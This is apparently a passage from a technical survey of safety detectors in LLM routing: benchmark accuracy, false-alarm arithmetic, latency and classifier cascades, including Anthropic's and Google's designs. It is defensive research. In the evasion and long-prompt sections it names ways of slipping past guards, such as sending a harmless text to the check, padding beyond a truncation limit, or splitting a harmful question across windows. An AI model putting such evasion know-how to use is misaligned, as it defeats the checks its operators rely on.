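The simplified encoder would also need new tests, because an attacker can search for prompts that a simplified detector misses. Small errors matter less when choosing between models, since a router that picks the second-best model slightly more often still performs almost as well.

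The more fundamental problem is that PPRoute assumes both sides follow the procedure, even if they try to learn more than they should. That is reasonable for a user who wants privacy, but not for one attempting a jailbreak, who could submit a harmless text to the hidden check and send a different one to the model. The system would need proof that the two texts are the same, which PPRoute does not provide. It would also have to give the result to someone who can enforce it, since an attacker's own software could ignore a warning.

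Separating the checks is more practical for now. Software on the user's side can look for personal data in readable text, because the user has no reason to evade it. The company that runs the chosen model can look for jailbreaks and hazards, because it has to read the text anyway. This separation means the operator loses the single policy that makes it attractive to put detectors in the routing rules, and can no longer use a jailbreak score to help choose the model.

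## How accurate the detectors are on real traffic

All five views assume that the detectors are accurate enough. A gate can't block, reroute or keep local a request that its detector misses, and flagging a harmless request usually makes the user worse off. Most published scores come from test sets in which harmful prompts are far more common than in real traffic, so we need some arithmetic to estimate from them how well a detector would work in a router.

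### The Artificial Analysis comparison

In its comparison with NVIDIA, Artificial Analysis gave every model the same 7,232 prompts from three public sets:

| Set | Prompts | Contents | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest | 1,699 | Synthetic and human-written prompts | Recognition of harmful requests |
| ToxicChat | 5,083 | Real prompts to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna | Performance on mostly harmless traffic |
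| XSTest | 450 | 250 safe prompts with alarming words, 200 unsafe prompts | False alarms caused by wording |

The headline score is the unweighted average of a model's F1 on the three sets. This keeps ToxicChat from dominating the score, but it gives each hand-written XSTest prompt roughly eleven times the influence of a prompt from a real user. The comparison includes several of NVIDIA's own models, though Artificial Analysis says it did the analysis independently. Artificial Analysis plots recall against specificity and names no overall winner. It recommends high specificity for consumer chat and high recall for clinical tools and child safety.

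A model's recall and specificity can differ widely. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026), which documents one of the guards in the comparison, reports 85% accuracy and an F1 of 0.85 on XSTest prompts. With 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, those figures imply that the guard caught about 191 of the unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged about 59 of the safe ones, for a recall of about 96% and a specificity of about 76% (between 72% and 83%, allowing for rounding).

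NVIDIA also ran the guard on three datasets that it assumes contain only harmless material. The false positive rate was 0.1% on science diagrams, 3% on exam questions and 6% on document images. Together with the 24% on XSTest, these figures show how much the false positive rate depends on which harmless material is tested.

For ToxicChat, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, compared their own small guard with 34 others. Five of the guards also appear in the Artificial Analysis comparison:

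| Guard | F1, Aegis 2.0 prompts | F1, ToxicChat | English injection attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 0.86 | 0.58 | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard | 0.87 | 0.51 | 85% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 0.86 | 0.49 | 83% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 0.76 | 0.30 | 71% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 66% |

The 0.87 may be too high, because that guard's training data overlaps with the Aegis test. Among the 15 guards that Oblakov and colleagues compared in detail, Shieldstral had the best ToxicChat score, at 0.61. Other set-ups can give higher scores. For example, *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) lists 0.71 for a guard called WildGuard.

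### Why F1 falls on real traffic

Every guard in the table scored much lower on ToxicChat than on Aegis 2.0, but part of that drop comes from F1 itself. F1 doesn't count the safe requests that a detector correctly lets through, so it falls when unsafe requests become rarer, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. A hypothetical detector with 90% recall and 95% specificity would have an F1 of 0.92 on XSTest, where 44% of prompts are unsafe, and 0.70 on ToxicChat, where about 7% are. If only 1% of requests were unsafe, its F1 would be 0.26.

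F1 can rise even when a guard's error rates get worse, if a larger share of the prompts is harmful. Oblakov and colleagues tested guards on Russian requests and on altered versions of the same kind of text. On the altered text, the larger Qwen3Guard's false positive rate rose from 3% to 5% and its miss rate from 8% to 15%, yet its F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.89. About 43% of the altered requests were harmful, compared with about 7% of the unaltered ones, a figure inferred from the scores.

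F1 also doesn't show whether a detector's errors are mostly misses or false alarms. Shieldstral's F1 of 0.61 on ToxicChat could mean that it caught 90% of the toxic prompts and flagged 8% of the harmless ones, or that it caught 55% and flagged 2%. The first result might be better for a children's app, and the second for a writing tool.

Guards can be compared more fairly on recall if each one's threshold is set so that all of them flag the same share of safe requests. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) does this with a limit of 5%. The guard it introduces caught 78.6% of harmful requests, and the next best model caught 66.1%. A DeepSeek model caught only 46.6%, although its F1 was almost the same as the new guard's (88.5% against 88.8%). The ranking deserves some caution because the new guard's developers chose the test.

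At their usual settings, some widely used guards miss many harmful requests. *RealGuard* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3, which Cloudflare's gateway uses, and found that it caught 63.4% of them. The newer, larger Llama Guard 4 caught 63.6%.

### Decision models and the default threshold

In 2026, several companies began selling decision models, which are fast, cheap classifiers that return a score for a question the operator chooses. TypeSafe was first, with Jev, followed by Perplexity, Liquid, Cloudflare and OpenAI. Red Hat, which supplies its own guardrails, has an interest in how these models compare with older guards. In October, *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, by Cyril and two Red Hat colleagues (2026), compared Jev with Red Hat's guardrails on safety performance, cost and latency.

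The result of any such comparison depends on the thresholds. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Saha and Husain (2026) warn that people often keep the default of 0.50 without checking whether it suits their task. A detector that gives most attacks a score of 0.4 and most harmless requests 0.1 separates them well, but at 0.50 it would miss most of the attacks, and an operator who tested it only at that threshold would wrongly reject it.

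### How rare attacks affect the share of true alarms

If 1% of 100,000 requests are unsafe, a detector with 90% recall and 95% specificity catches 900 of the 1,000 unsafe requests. It also flags 5% of the 99,000 safe requests, or 4,950. Only 900 of its 5,850 alarms, about 15%, are correct.

The share of alarms that are right is called precision. If π is the share of requests that are unsafe (the base rate), r is the recall and f is the false positive rate, then

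precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

With recall fixed at 90%, precision varies as follows:

| Unsafe share of requests | f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 8% | 47% |

When unsafe requests are rare, better recall improves precision only slightly. In the example with 100,000 requests, perfect recall would raise precision from 15% to 17%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to 27%.

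A detector's precision may be much lower in deployment than on a benchmark, because unsafe requests can be rarer in real traffic. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports 91.8% precision for its companion input guard, which flagged 4.3% of safe prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. If those error rates held on traffic with 1% unsafe requests, precision would be about 17.5%.

Few operators know their base rate. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through similar figures for defences against AI-assisted deception, recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates. It also suggests checking only at high-value decision points, where attacks make up a larger share of the traffic being checked. A bank could run its strictest check on requests to move money and skip it for questions about opening hours.

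### False alarms when any detector can block

A router often runs several detectors and blocks a request if any of them fires. If three detectors each wrongly flag 2% of safe requests, independently of one another, the share of safe requests that at least one flags is

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

In the same example, that would be about 5,800 of the 99,000 harmless requests. With 12 detectors, one for each MLCommons category, 21.5% of harmless requests would be stopped. To keep the total at or below 2% with three detectors, an operator needs each one to flag no more than about 0.67% of harmless requests.

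Real detectors' errors aren't independent. If all three wrongly flagged the same prompts, the combined false alarm rate would stay at 2%, and if they never made the same mistake, it would be 6%. Two detectors that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 10% if both miss the same attacks. Detectors with similar training data therefore produce fewer combined false alarms than the formula predicts, but they also catch fewer attacks.

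Long documents raise the false positive rate even with one detector. HaloGuard 1.0 divides a long input into overlapping windows and flags the whole input if it classifies any window as unsafe. With 20 windows and a 0.5% false positive rate for each, the detector would flag up to 10% of harmless documents.

An operator can reduce false alarms by requiring two detectors out of three to agree. If each detector has a 2% false positive rate and 90% recall, and their errors are independent, this rule would stop 0.12% of safe requests and catch 97% of unsafe ones. Correlated errors would shrink that gain. Voting also works only if the detectors look for the same thing, since detectors for jailbreaks, weapons and personal data can disagree even when each is correct.

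### New datasets and attack types

A detector can learn to recognise the dataset a prompt came from instead of what makes the prompt harmful. If all the attacks in its training data come from one collection and all the harmless prompts from another, differences in length or punctuation are enough to separate them.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measures this effect with 18 datasets. Its detectors are simple classifiers trained on a language model's internal activity. In ordinary cross-validation, the test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts. In a stricter test, the researchers left one whole dataset out of training and tested the detector on it. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Ordinary cross-validation overstated AUC by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points relative to the stricter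 test. Accuracy on individual datasets was 1 to 25 points lower in the stricter test.

The same study found that a classifier could identify a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, and that 28% to 44% of its attack detectors' top features were shortcuts tied to particular datasets. A router's text encoder may use different shortcuts, but its developers can run the same test.

False alarm rates also change from one dataset to another. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) examines detectors that also read a model's internal activity, using pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same topic. With thresholds carried over from other data, its main detectors blocked most of the harmless requests, and even its reference detectors blocked 9 to 18 of 70. Low false alarm rates on a standard benchmark did not carry over to these requests, which are the kind a toxicologist or security engineer routinely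 sends.

HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 2% of harmless requests and missed 5% of harmful ones on the unaltered Russian requests in its developers' own test. Across all 19 groups of benchmarks, it flagged 27% of harmless requests and missed 16% of harmful ones. It also caught 99.9% of Russian injection attacks, but Oblakov and colleagues disclose that at least 27% of that test set overlaps with its training data.

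### New languages and formats

The evidence on languages is more mixed. Oblakov and colleagues tested 15 guards on 4,417 injection attacks, in English and in Russian translation. Ten guards caught more of the attacks in Russian. The five that caught fewer included all three Llama Guard models, and Llama Guard 4's detection rate fell from 66% in English to 53% in Russian. Because the set contains only attacks, a guard that flagged Russian text more often, whether or not it was harmful, would also seem to improve.

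IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* is further evidence that detectors don't fail in every new language. IBM had trained its Granite Guardian models only on English, yet they took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, whose 40 datasets include French, German, Italian and Spanish. The best scores were around 85% or 86%. Those four languages are close to English and common on the web, so the result is weak evidence about Thai or Swahili. NVIDIA's multilingual F1 scores for Nemotron 3.5 range from 0.71 to 0.97 across benchmarks.

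A change of task can reduce accuracy more. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on curated violations and on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can take over an AI agent that uses tools. The guard caught 85% of the curated violations with 9% false blocks, but only 54% of the injected instructions with 10% false blocks. An instruction to send a file to a stranger contains nothing hateful or violent, and Llama Guard's hazard categories barely cover it.

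A guard can't distinguish harmful from harmless content that arrives through a channel it doesn't read. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested two text-only guards on harmful and harmless content sent through such a channel. The guards blocked none of 300 inputs, although both separated harmful from harmless requests well in ordinary text. A guard that could read both channels performed about equally well in each. An operator who adds images or voice to an application therefore needs to check that every detector in the policy receives the new input.

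### Deliberate evasion and layered checks

Unlike users who switch languages, attackers try to fool the detector and adapt to it, so results on a fixed test set tend to overstate its accuracy against them. Oblakov and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed against their published model. Wang and colleagues criticise guards in general because many work well only against particular types of attack or with particular models.

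Defenders reply that an attacker has to get past more than one filter. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* with 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They applied established jailbreak techniques and ran the filters on both the prompt and the answer. Nearly every technique could be detected by at least one filter. Some of the more advanced attacks escaped detection, but they were less effective.

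A second check can stop many attacks that the first misses. In one of their tests, which used one attack technique and Llama 3.1 8B as the main model, Llama Guard caught 56% of the attacks at the input and 61% at the output. Only 20% passed both checks, close to the 17% that would pass if the errors were independent. But another filter caught only 5% of the same attacks at the input and 24% at the output, and 76% passed both checks.

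Counting an attack as caught when at least one filter flags it also overstates how well a typical filter works alone. Across nine attack techniques against the same model, 15% to 37% of attacks passed both checks of an average filter, depending on the technique. An operator could run all the filters and block anything that any of them flags, but would then get the false alarms of every filter. Xin and colleagues conclude that filters need a better balance between recall and precision.

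However, these pass rates overstate the harm, because they include attacks that the main model refused. With one technique, the model gave a harmful answer only 6% of the time without any filter, so an output check had little to find. The model's own refusals are another layer of protection, and *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, December 2026) introduced an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests, including disguised ones, while still answering harmless ones. An operator should measure the two layers separately, because a gate that blocks 95 of 100 attacks adds no protection if the model would have refused the same 95.

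Output checks also make errors. *RealGuard* found that Llama Guard 3 caught 53.6% of harmful answers, compared with 63.4% of harmful requests. *Iris Content Guard* reports the opposite for its guard, which caught 93.2% of harmful answers and 78.6% of harmful requests. If the Iris guard's errors at the two stages were independent, the two checks together would catch about 98.5% of the harmful requests that the main model answered, but would also flag nearly 10% of harmless exchanges.

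### How much accuracy each use needs

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which compares 14 guards on 79,331 samples, argues that recall matters most because a missed threat is worse than a false alarm. That may be true of a single request, but in the example above, a gate with a 5% false positive rate raises 4,950 false alarms for every 100 threats it misses. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the flagged requests.

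Using the losses assigned earlier to a weapons request, a flagged request with a 15% chance of being harmful has an average loss of 0.78 if the router switches it to a weaker model, 0.85 if it refuses and about 15 if it forwards the request to the strong model. Switching is therefore slightly better than refusing. If 10% of all requests were harmful, 67% of flagged requests would be harmful, and refusing would be much better, with an average loss of 0.33 against 2.73 for switching. The same detector can thus be accurate enough to justify switching on one service and refusing on another. OpenAI and Anthropic have received complaints about false alarms even when the request was only switched, so the effect of switching on users is not negligible.

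When a detector is used only for logging, false alarms mainly waste staff time. A reviewer who spends one minute on each of the 5,850 alarms would need about 98 hours and would find 900 real cases. This many false alarms is more tolerable in logging than at a live gate, and the operator can limit review to the alarms with the highest scores.

Requiring two detectors to match before a routing rule applies reduces false alarms but adds misses. The vLLM router's subject classifier was right on about 78% of new questions. If it recognises finance at that rate and a jailbreak detector catches 90% of attacks, a rule that requires both will apply to only about 70% of attacks on the finance service, assuming independent errors. The other 30% need a general fallback rule.

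The case for a shared hazard list depends on detectors being accurate in each category, and an average can hide a weak one. The Iris guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall but 61.1% of those about chemical weapons, where another model did better. Operators who write their own policies need to know how accurate a detector is under their own text. When NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3.5 with policies for five kinds of business, scores without written reasoning ranged from 0.72 for game development to 1.00 for Arabic language learning. Turning on reasoning raised the game development score to 0.83 but lowered the film production score from 0.86 to 0.73.

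Local processing needs high recall for private items, but a false alarm only makes the answer somewhat weaker. Detection thresholds can therefore be low, as long as the local model is good enough to answer the extra requests.

### A test on the operator's own traffic

None of the comparisons above used a router's own traffic. ToxicChat comes closest, but its prompts date from 2023 or earlier and came from people trying out a free demo. To find out whether a detector is good enough, an operator would have to have people label a random sample of recent requests under the operator's own policy, without seeing the detector's results. The operator could then set every detector to the same false positive rate and compare recall for each category and language. It should also test thresholds chosen on one department's traffic against another department's, following the approach of *When Benchmarks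 Lie*. Running the main model without the gate on a safe copy of the system would show which attacks the model refuses by itself.

A detector's recall is hard to measure on real traffic because unsafe requests are rare. To measure a recall of about 90% to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, an operator needs about 384 unsafe requests. If 1% of traffic is unsafe, people would have to label around 38,400 requests to find that many.

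Labelling all the alarms and only a sample of the rest takes less work. In the example with 100,000 requests, the operator would label the 5,850 alarms and perhaps 10,000 of the 94,150 requests that passed. That sample would contain about 11 misses, so few that the true recall could be anywhere from about 83% to 95%. Sampling more heavily from requests that scored just below the threshold would narrow the range if most of the misses are there. Every version of the test requires people to read a large number of users' requests, and an operator that handles medical or legal text may not be allowed to let them.

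## What the gate costs in time and computing

Even a detector accurate enough to deploy must run on every request. Artificial Analysis calls this "a tax on every request" because a guard adds delay and expense but no feature that users asked for. Liu and colleagues claim "zero added latency" for the vLLM router because its safety detectors run at the same time as its other detectors.

### When a parallel check adds no delay

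If the safety check takes S milliseconds and the slowest other check takes R, running one after the other takes S + R milliseconds. When they run in parallel, the total is the longer of the two times, so the safety check adds no delay as long as S is no larger than R and the hardware can run both at full speed.

On an NVIDIA A100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres, the router's subject classifier has a median delay of 60 ms, and most of its other trained classifiers take 50 to 55 ms. The table of delays omits the jailbreak and personal data detectors, but a detector of similar size would finish at about the same time as the subject classifier. Keyword rules take less than 0.1 ms, so an operator who routes by keyword alone and then adds a jailbreak classifier would wait about 50 ms longer. If a similarity rule that takes 15 ms is already running, the extra wait would be about 35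 ms.

Adding detectors makes slow requests more common, even when each detector has its own hardware. The subject classifier takes more than 120 ms on 1% of requests. If three detectors each did so independently, about 3% of requests would wait longer than 120 ms (1 − 0.99³). On its slowest requests, the subject classifier alone exceeds the team's target of less than 100 ms for all signals together.

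Another of the paper's claims also suggests that detectors running in parallel slow each other down. Liu and colleagues say that running only the three to five signals a typical policy needs cuts total delay by 50% to 70%. If the detectors didn't affect each other's speed, leaving some out would help only when the slowest was among them. In the sample policy for a developer tool, the slowest remaining signal takes 50 ms instead of 60, which would cut the delay by only 17%. A cut of 50% or more is easier to explain if the detectors compete for the same hardware.

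### Three classifiers on one GPU

The paper's speed tests on a newer GPU, AMD's MI300X, suggest that they do compete. All figures are in milliseconds, and the last three columns are for the subject, jailbreak and personal data classifiers running in parallel:

| Prompt length in tokens | One classifier, CPU | One classifier, GPU | Three, standard attention | Three, flash attention | Three, flash attention, 20 requests at once |
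|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 120 | 6 | 19 | 19 | 142 |
| 1,024 | 263 | 8 | 26 | 23 | 189 |
| 2,048 | 809 | 14 | 51 | 32 | 275 |
| 4,096 | 2,664 | 58 | 167 | 51 | 521 |
| 8,192 | 9,656 | 237 | Out of memory | 105 | 1,058 |

At 512 tokens, one classifier takes 6 ms and three in parallel take 19 ms, about as long as running them one after another would. At 4,096 tokens, one takes 58 ms and three take 167 ms, slightly less than three times 58. The single-classifier figures cover only the model's run time, while the three-classifier figures cover the whole classification step, so part of the 19 ms may be overhead that a single classifier would also have. But a few milliseconds of overhead can't explain the gap between 58 and 167 ms.

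The improvement in the fifth column comes from flash attention. Attention is the step in which an encoder compares every token with every other. The standard method stores the whole table of comparisons, which grows with the square of the prompt's length. Flash attention works through the table in small tiles and never stores all of it. At 4,096 tokens, three classifiers with flash attention are slightly faster than one without it.

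Requests still queue with flash attention. If 20 prompts of 4,096 tokens arrive together and the GPU handles them one at a time, at 51 ms each, the tenth finishes after 510 ms. The measured median was close to that, at 521 ms, and Liu and colleagues also conclude that the GPU processes requests one at a time.

At 51 ms per request, one GPU can check about 20 such prompts a second, but delays rise well before that limit. For requests that arrive at random, queuing theory gives an average wait of ρs / (2(1 − ρ)), where s is the time per check and ρ is the share of time the GPU is busy. This adds about 25 ms to the check when the GPU is busy 50% of the time, and about 100 ms at 80%. Timing the detectors on an idle machine misses this delay. Artificial Analysis, for example, timed guards with one request in flight at a time, which allows a fair comparison between models but excludes queuing.

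Cheaper hardware widens the range further. On an NVIDIA L4, a related encoder took 94 ms for 1,000 tokens and 955 ms for 4,000. With ten requests at once, the 4,000-token prompts took a median of 9.4 seconds, and 7% of them failed because the GPU ran out of memory. As with Cloudflare's gateway, safety then depends on whether a failed check lets the request through.

### Shared weights save memory but not computation

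The router's classifiers can share one base model, with each adding its own adapter, a small set of extra weights trained with LoRA. Six separate classifiers would need 3,438 MB. Liu and colleagues estimate that one base model with six adapters needs 575 MB, assuming each adapter adds about 0.02% to the model. But the project trained 2.15% of the parameters for its published safety classifier. Six adapters of that size would bring the total to about 647 MB, still less than a fifth of what six separate classifiers would need.

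The adapters don't reduce the work, because each one changes the calculations inside the base model. The intermediate results for the jailbreak task therefore can't be reused for the personal data task, and every task needs its own full pass through the network, as Liu and colleagues state.

Two other designs do share computation. An encoder with several output layers, like the one Red Hat describes, processes the text once and uses the result for more than one label. The router can also use one embedding model for both its similarity rules and its comparison with known attacks. If it has already converted the latest message into a vector, checking that vector against a few stored attacks takes almost no extra time. Checking the whole history is slower, since embedding 20 earlier messages at 15 ms each would take 300 ms unless the router had kept their vectors.

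### Small detectors and their slowest requests

*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard built around such a vector. The guard decodes any text hidden in Base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits), converts the prompt into a vector with a 33-million-parameter model, and passes the vector to a small classifier. Computing the vector takes 35.3 ms, and the fastest classifier takes 2.3 ms. The guard would add little more than 2.3 ms in a router that already had a suitable vector.

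Over the full pipeline, LightGBM, a decision-tree method, averaged 54.9 ms with 95.8% recall, and another classifier averaged 69.8 ms with 95.9% recall. The paper's headline combines the second classifier's recall with an "end-to-end" time of 37.6 ms, which is LightGBM's time for the vector and classifier steps alone.

Both averages are within the 100 ms limit that Ahmed and colleagues set for real-time use, but the slowest requests exceed it. The 99th-percentile delay was 285 ms for LightGBM and 464 ms for the other classifier. Each figure comes from only 100 prompts, so one or two slow requests could have produced it. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the extra time to data conversion, GPU scheduling and memory clean-up, all of which a production service would also have.

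Some detectors don't need a GPU at all. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, compared simple classifiers that count words and letter sequences with neural networks:

| Classifier | Runs on | Delay | Cost per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | CPU | 3.4 ms | $0.17 |
| LightGBM | CPU | 49.4 ms | $2.77 |
| Mamba, 130 million parameters | GPU | 24.3 ms | $6.80 |
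| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | GPU | 48.5 ms | $13.54 |

On attacks from familiar sources, all four had an F1 between 0.96 and 0.97. The dollar figures are rough because Majhi and colleagues measured the delays on a 32-core server and an A100 but used the rental prices of much smaller machines. They also assumed one request at a time, although a GPU can often process several together at a lower cost per request.

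Even the most expensive of these detectors adds little to the price of an answer. On RouterArena, the vLLM router's answers cost $110 per million requests. Mamba would add about 6% to that and Gemma about 12%. For most operators, then, a small detector's delay matters more than its price. A guard with billions of parameters that writes out its reasoning can cost far more.

### Cascades

A cascade runs a cheap detector on every request and passes only the doubtful ones to an expensive detector. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a cheap layer quickly rejected most candidates. If the cheap detector costs c₁, the expensive one costs c₂, and a share q of requests goes on to the expensive one, then

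average cost = c₁ + q·c₂

Suppose a fast detector checks every request in 5 ms, and a slow one spends another 300 ms on the 10% that look dangerous. The average delay is 5 + 0.1 × 300 = 35 ms, but 90% of requests take 5 ms and the rest take 305 ms. A toxicologist might wait 305 ms for nearly every question while other users notice no delay.

Under this formula, a cascade saves time over running the second detector on everything only if q is below 1 − c₁/c₂, which is about 98% in the example. If the first detector is the slower of the two, this limit is negative and the cascade can't save time at any q.

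Majhi and colleagues' cascade, GuardChain, was slower on familiar data than its final detector running alone. It tries fixed text patterns first, then LightGBM, and finally Mamba on a GPU. LightGBM passes a request to Mamba if the request's score is within 0.15 of the midpoint. Only 1.9% of requests reached the GPU, yet the average delay was 32.8 ms, compared with 24.3 ms for Mamba alone. The hardware for LightGBM is cheaper to rent, but LightGBM takes twice as long as Mamba. GuardChain was also less accurate, with an F1 of 0.91 against Mamba's 0.96. Much of that loss came from the text patterns. Adding them to LightGBM lowered its F1 from 0.97 to 0.91, and the later detectors can't correct the patterns' decisions.

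The support vector machine would be a better first stage. In one test, it forwarded fewer than 8% of familiar requests and missed fewer than 4% of attacks. By the formula, a cascade from the support vector machine to Mamba would take at most about 5.3 ms on average.

Attacks from unfamiliar sources are a more serious problem. Mamba alone caught 97.5% of them, but the full cascade caught only 40%, because it sends Mamba only the doubtful cases and LightGBM had confidently labelled most of these attacks harmless. Majhi and colleagues report that 72% of the attacks never reached the GPU, but their counts imply at most 60%, since Mamba recovered 397 of the 2,307 attacks included in the 72%. Widening the band of doubtful scores from 0.05 to 0.15 raised F1 on attacks from unfamiliar sources from 0.48 to 0.57 and added about 3.5 ms.

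The band also has to suit the detector's threshold. For toxic language, LightGBM worked best with a threshold of 0.15 rather than 0.5, and the fixed band then sent 99.5% of requests to the GPU.

### Learning which requests to pass on

A detector's uncertainty only imperfectly predicts whether a larger detector would do better. In *SafeRoute*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict this directly. They ran the one-billion and eight-billion-parameter versions of Llama Guard 3 on labelled examples, and counted an example as hard only if the smaller model was wrong and the larger one was right. The network learned to recognise hard examples from the internal state that the smaller model already computes just before its output.

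On one benchmark, a perfect chooser would have used the large guard for 5.3% of examples and reached an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the small guard alone and 0.71 for the large one. It beats both because it also keeps the small guard's correct verdicts where the large guard is wrong. SafeRoute sent 19.7% of examples to the large guard and averaged an F1 of 0.755 across six benchmarks. If computation rises in proportion to model size, with the small guard using 1 unit per example and the large guard 8, SafeRoute used 1 + 0.197 × 8, or about 2.6 units per example, compared with 8 for running the large guard on everything.

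SafeRoute identified the hard examples better than the small guard's uncertainty did, with an average F1 of 0.50 against 0.35. Uncertainty flags examples that the large guard would also get wrong, and it misses confident mistakes of the kind that hurt GuardChain. SafeRoute can learn to spot such mistakes only if its training data contain similar ones, which Lee and colleagues list as a limitation. When they also gave the network information from the large guard, its choices improved, but the system became slower than running the large guard on every example.

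### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

The best-documented cascade in production guards Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. The researchers estimated the extra computing by counting the tokens each classifier would read and write on 1,000 real conversations. *Exstill* (2026) reports the result as 23.7% of the computing needed to run the model.

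Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe three successors. They measured each system's computing cost relative to an updated form of the original pair and paid people to attack all four:

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
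| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a large classifier | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Reading each answer together with its prompt made attacks harder, because a user can tell the model to call a chemical a food flavouring so that the answer looks harmless by itself. But it also took 50% more compute. The cascade in the third row reduced compute by running a small classifier on every request and sending only about 10% of traffic to the large one. The small classifier was about a third of the large one's size, so the average compute was 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 of running the large one on everything. The small classifier accounted for 77% of that, so any further large saving had to come from it.

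For the final version, Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the internal activity Claude has already computed at each token. In their worked example for an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate guard with four billion parameters. On a month of real traffic, the probe passed 5.5% to the large classifier, and the final score combined the two. Exstill puts this design's overhead at roughly 1% of computing.

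The saving doesn't seem to have weakened the protection, but the data can't show that the protection improved. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous cascade's rate, they would have found 1.7 on average, and they would have found one or none about half the time.

Google uses a similar design for Gemini. According to *Exstill*, its probe defers about 8% of traffic to a language model and does better than that model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Both figures can be right only if the deferred requests are unusually cheap to check, because checking 8% of average requests would cost about a twelfth as much as checking all of them. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) applies the same principle inside a single probe, which calculates its more complex terms only when the simpler ones leave the verdict uncertain.

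A probe works on the model that is writing the answer, so a router has to choose a model before the probe can run. The probe's result can therefore stop an answer but can't influence the original choice of model. Each self-hosted model also needs its own probe.

### Long prompts and unread text

The simplest way to limit the delay on a long prompt is to read only the beginning. Cutting a prompt from 4,096 tokens to 512 reduces one GPU classifier's time from 58 to 6 ms. It also leaves seven-eighths of the text unread, so an attacker needs only 512 tokens of harmless padding to get past the check. Reading both the beginning and the end is better, though an attacker can then put the harmful text in the middle.

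Alternatively, the operator can split the text into overlapping windows. A prompt of 8,192 tokens makes 21 windows of 512 tokens, each overlapping the next by 128. At 6 ms each, they take 126 ms, compared with 237 ms for a single pass with standard attention. On a CPU, splitting the text would cut the time from 9.7 seconds to about 2.5. With flash attention, most of this advantage disappears, because three classifiers together process the whole text in 105 ms.

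The long-context encoder in Liu and colleagues' router can read up to 32,768 tokens at once, so the router splits only longer prompts into windows. On the MI300X, three classifiers took 756 ms to process a prompt of that length, and a median of 9.9 seconds when 20 such prompts arrived at once. An operator who can't accept such delays must either leave some text unread or refuse very long prompts.

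Checking text in windows also misses attacks that are spread across several of them. Cunningham and colleagues describe prompts that split a harmful question among the functions of a program and ask the model to reassemble it, so each window might contain one harmless-looking word. Exstill reports that moving from short inputs to long ones was the hardest part of building the Gemini cascade.

### Starting the model before the check finishes

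Artificial Analysis notes that input checks can often run alongside the main model. If the check takes 60 ms and the model needs 400 ms to produce its first word, the check finishes first and the user notices no delay. A check that takes 600 ms would delay the first word by 200 ms, instead of the 600 ms it would add if it ran before the model.

A router can start a model before the safety verdict arrives only if it knows which model to start. When the verdict helps decide the route, the router could start the usual model and cancel it if the verdict selects a different one. If the verdict changes the route for 5% of requests, the operator wastes the work the usual model did on those requests. On a long prompt that waste can be large, because the model may have processed most of the input before the verdict arrives.

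The router can't start the usual model before the check finishes if the check is meant to keep personal data away from that model. An agent that starts early also has to wait for the verdict before it uses a tool, because the router can discard a paragraph nobody has read but can't take back an email the agent has sent.

### Holding back streamed answers

An output check can't start until the model has written some text. Suppose a model writes 500 tokens at 50 tokens a second. If the gateway holds the answer until it is complete, the user sees nothing for ten seconds plus the time for the check. If the gateway checks and releases the text in batches of 50 tokens, the first words appear after about one second plus one check, and the last words arrive only one check later than they would without the gate. If the gateway shows text immediately and cuts the answer off if a check flags it, there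 is no delay, but the user may already have read the harmful part.

Artificial Analysis points out that some guards can judge the prompt and the answer in one call. This avoids running the guard twice, but the main model then answers a harmful prompt in full before anything blocks it.

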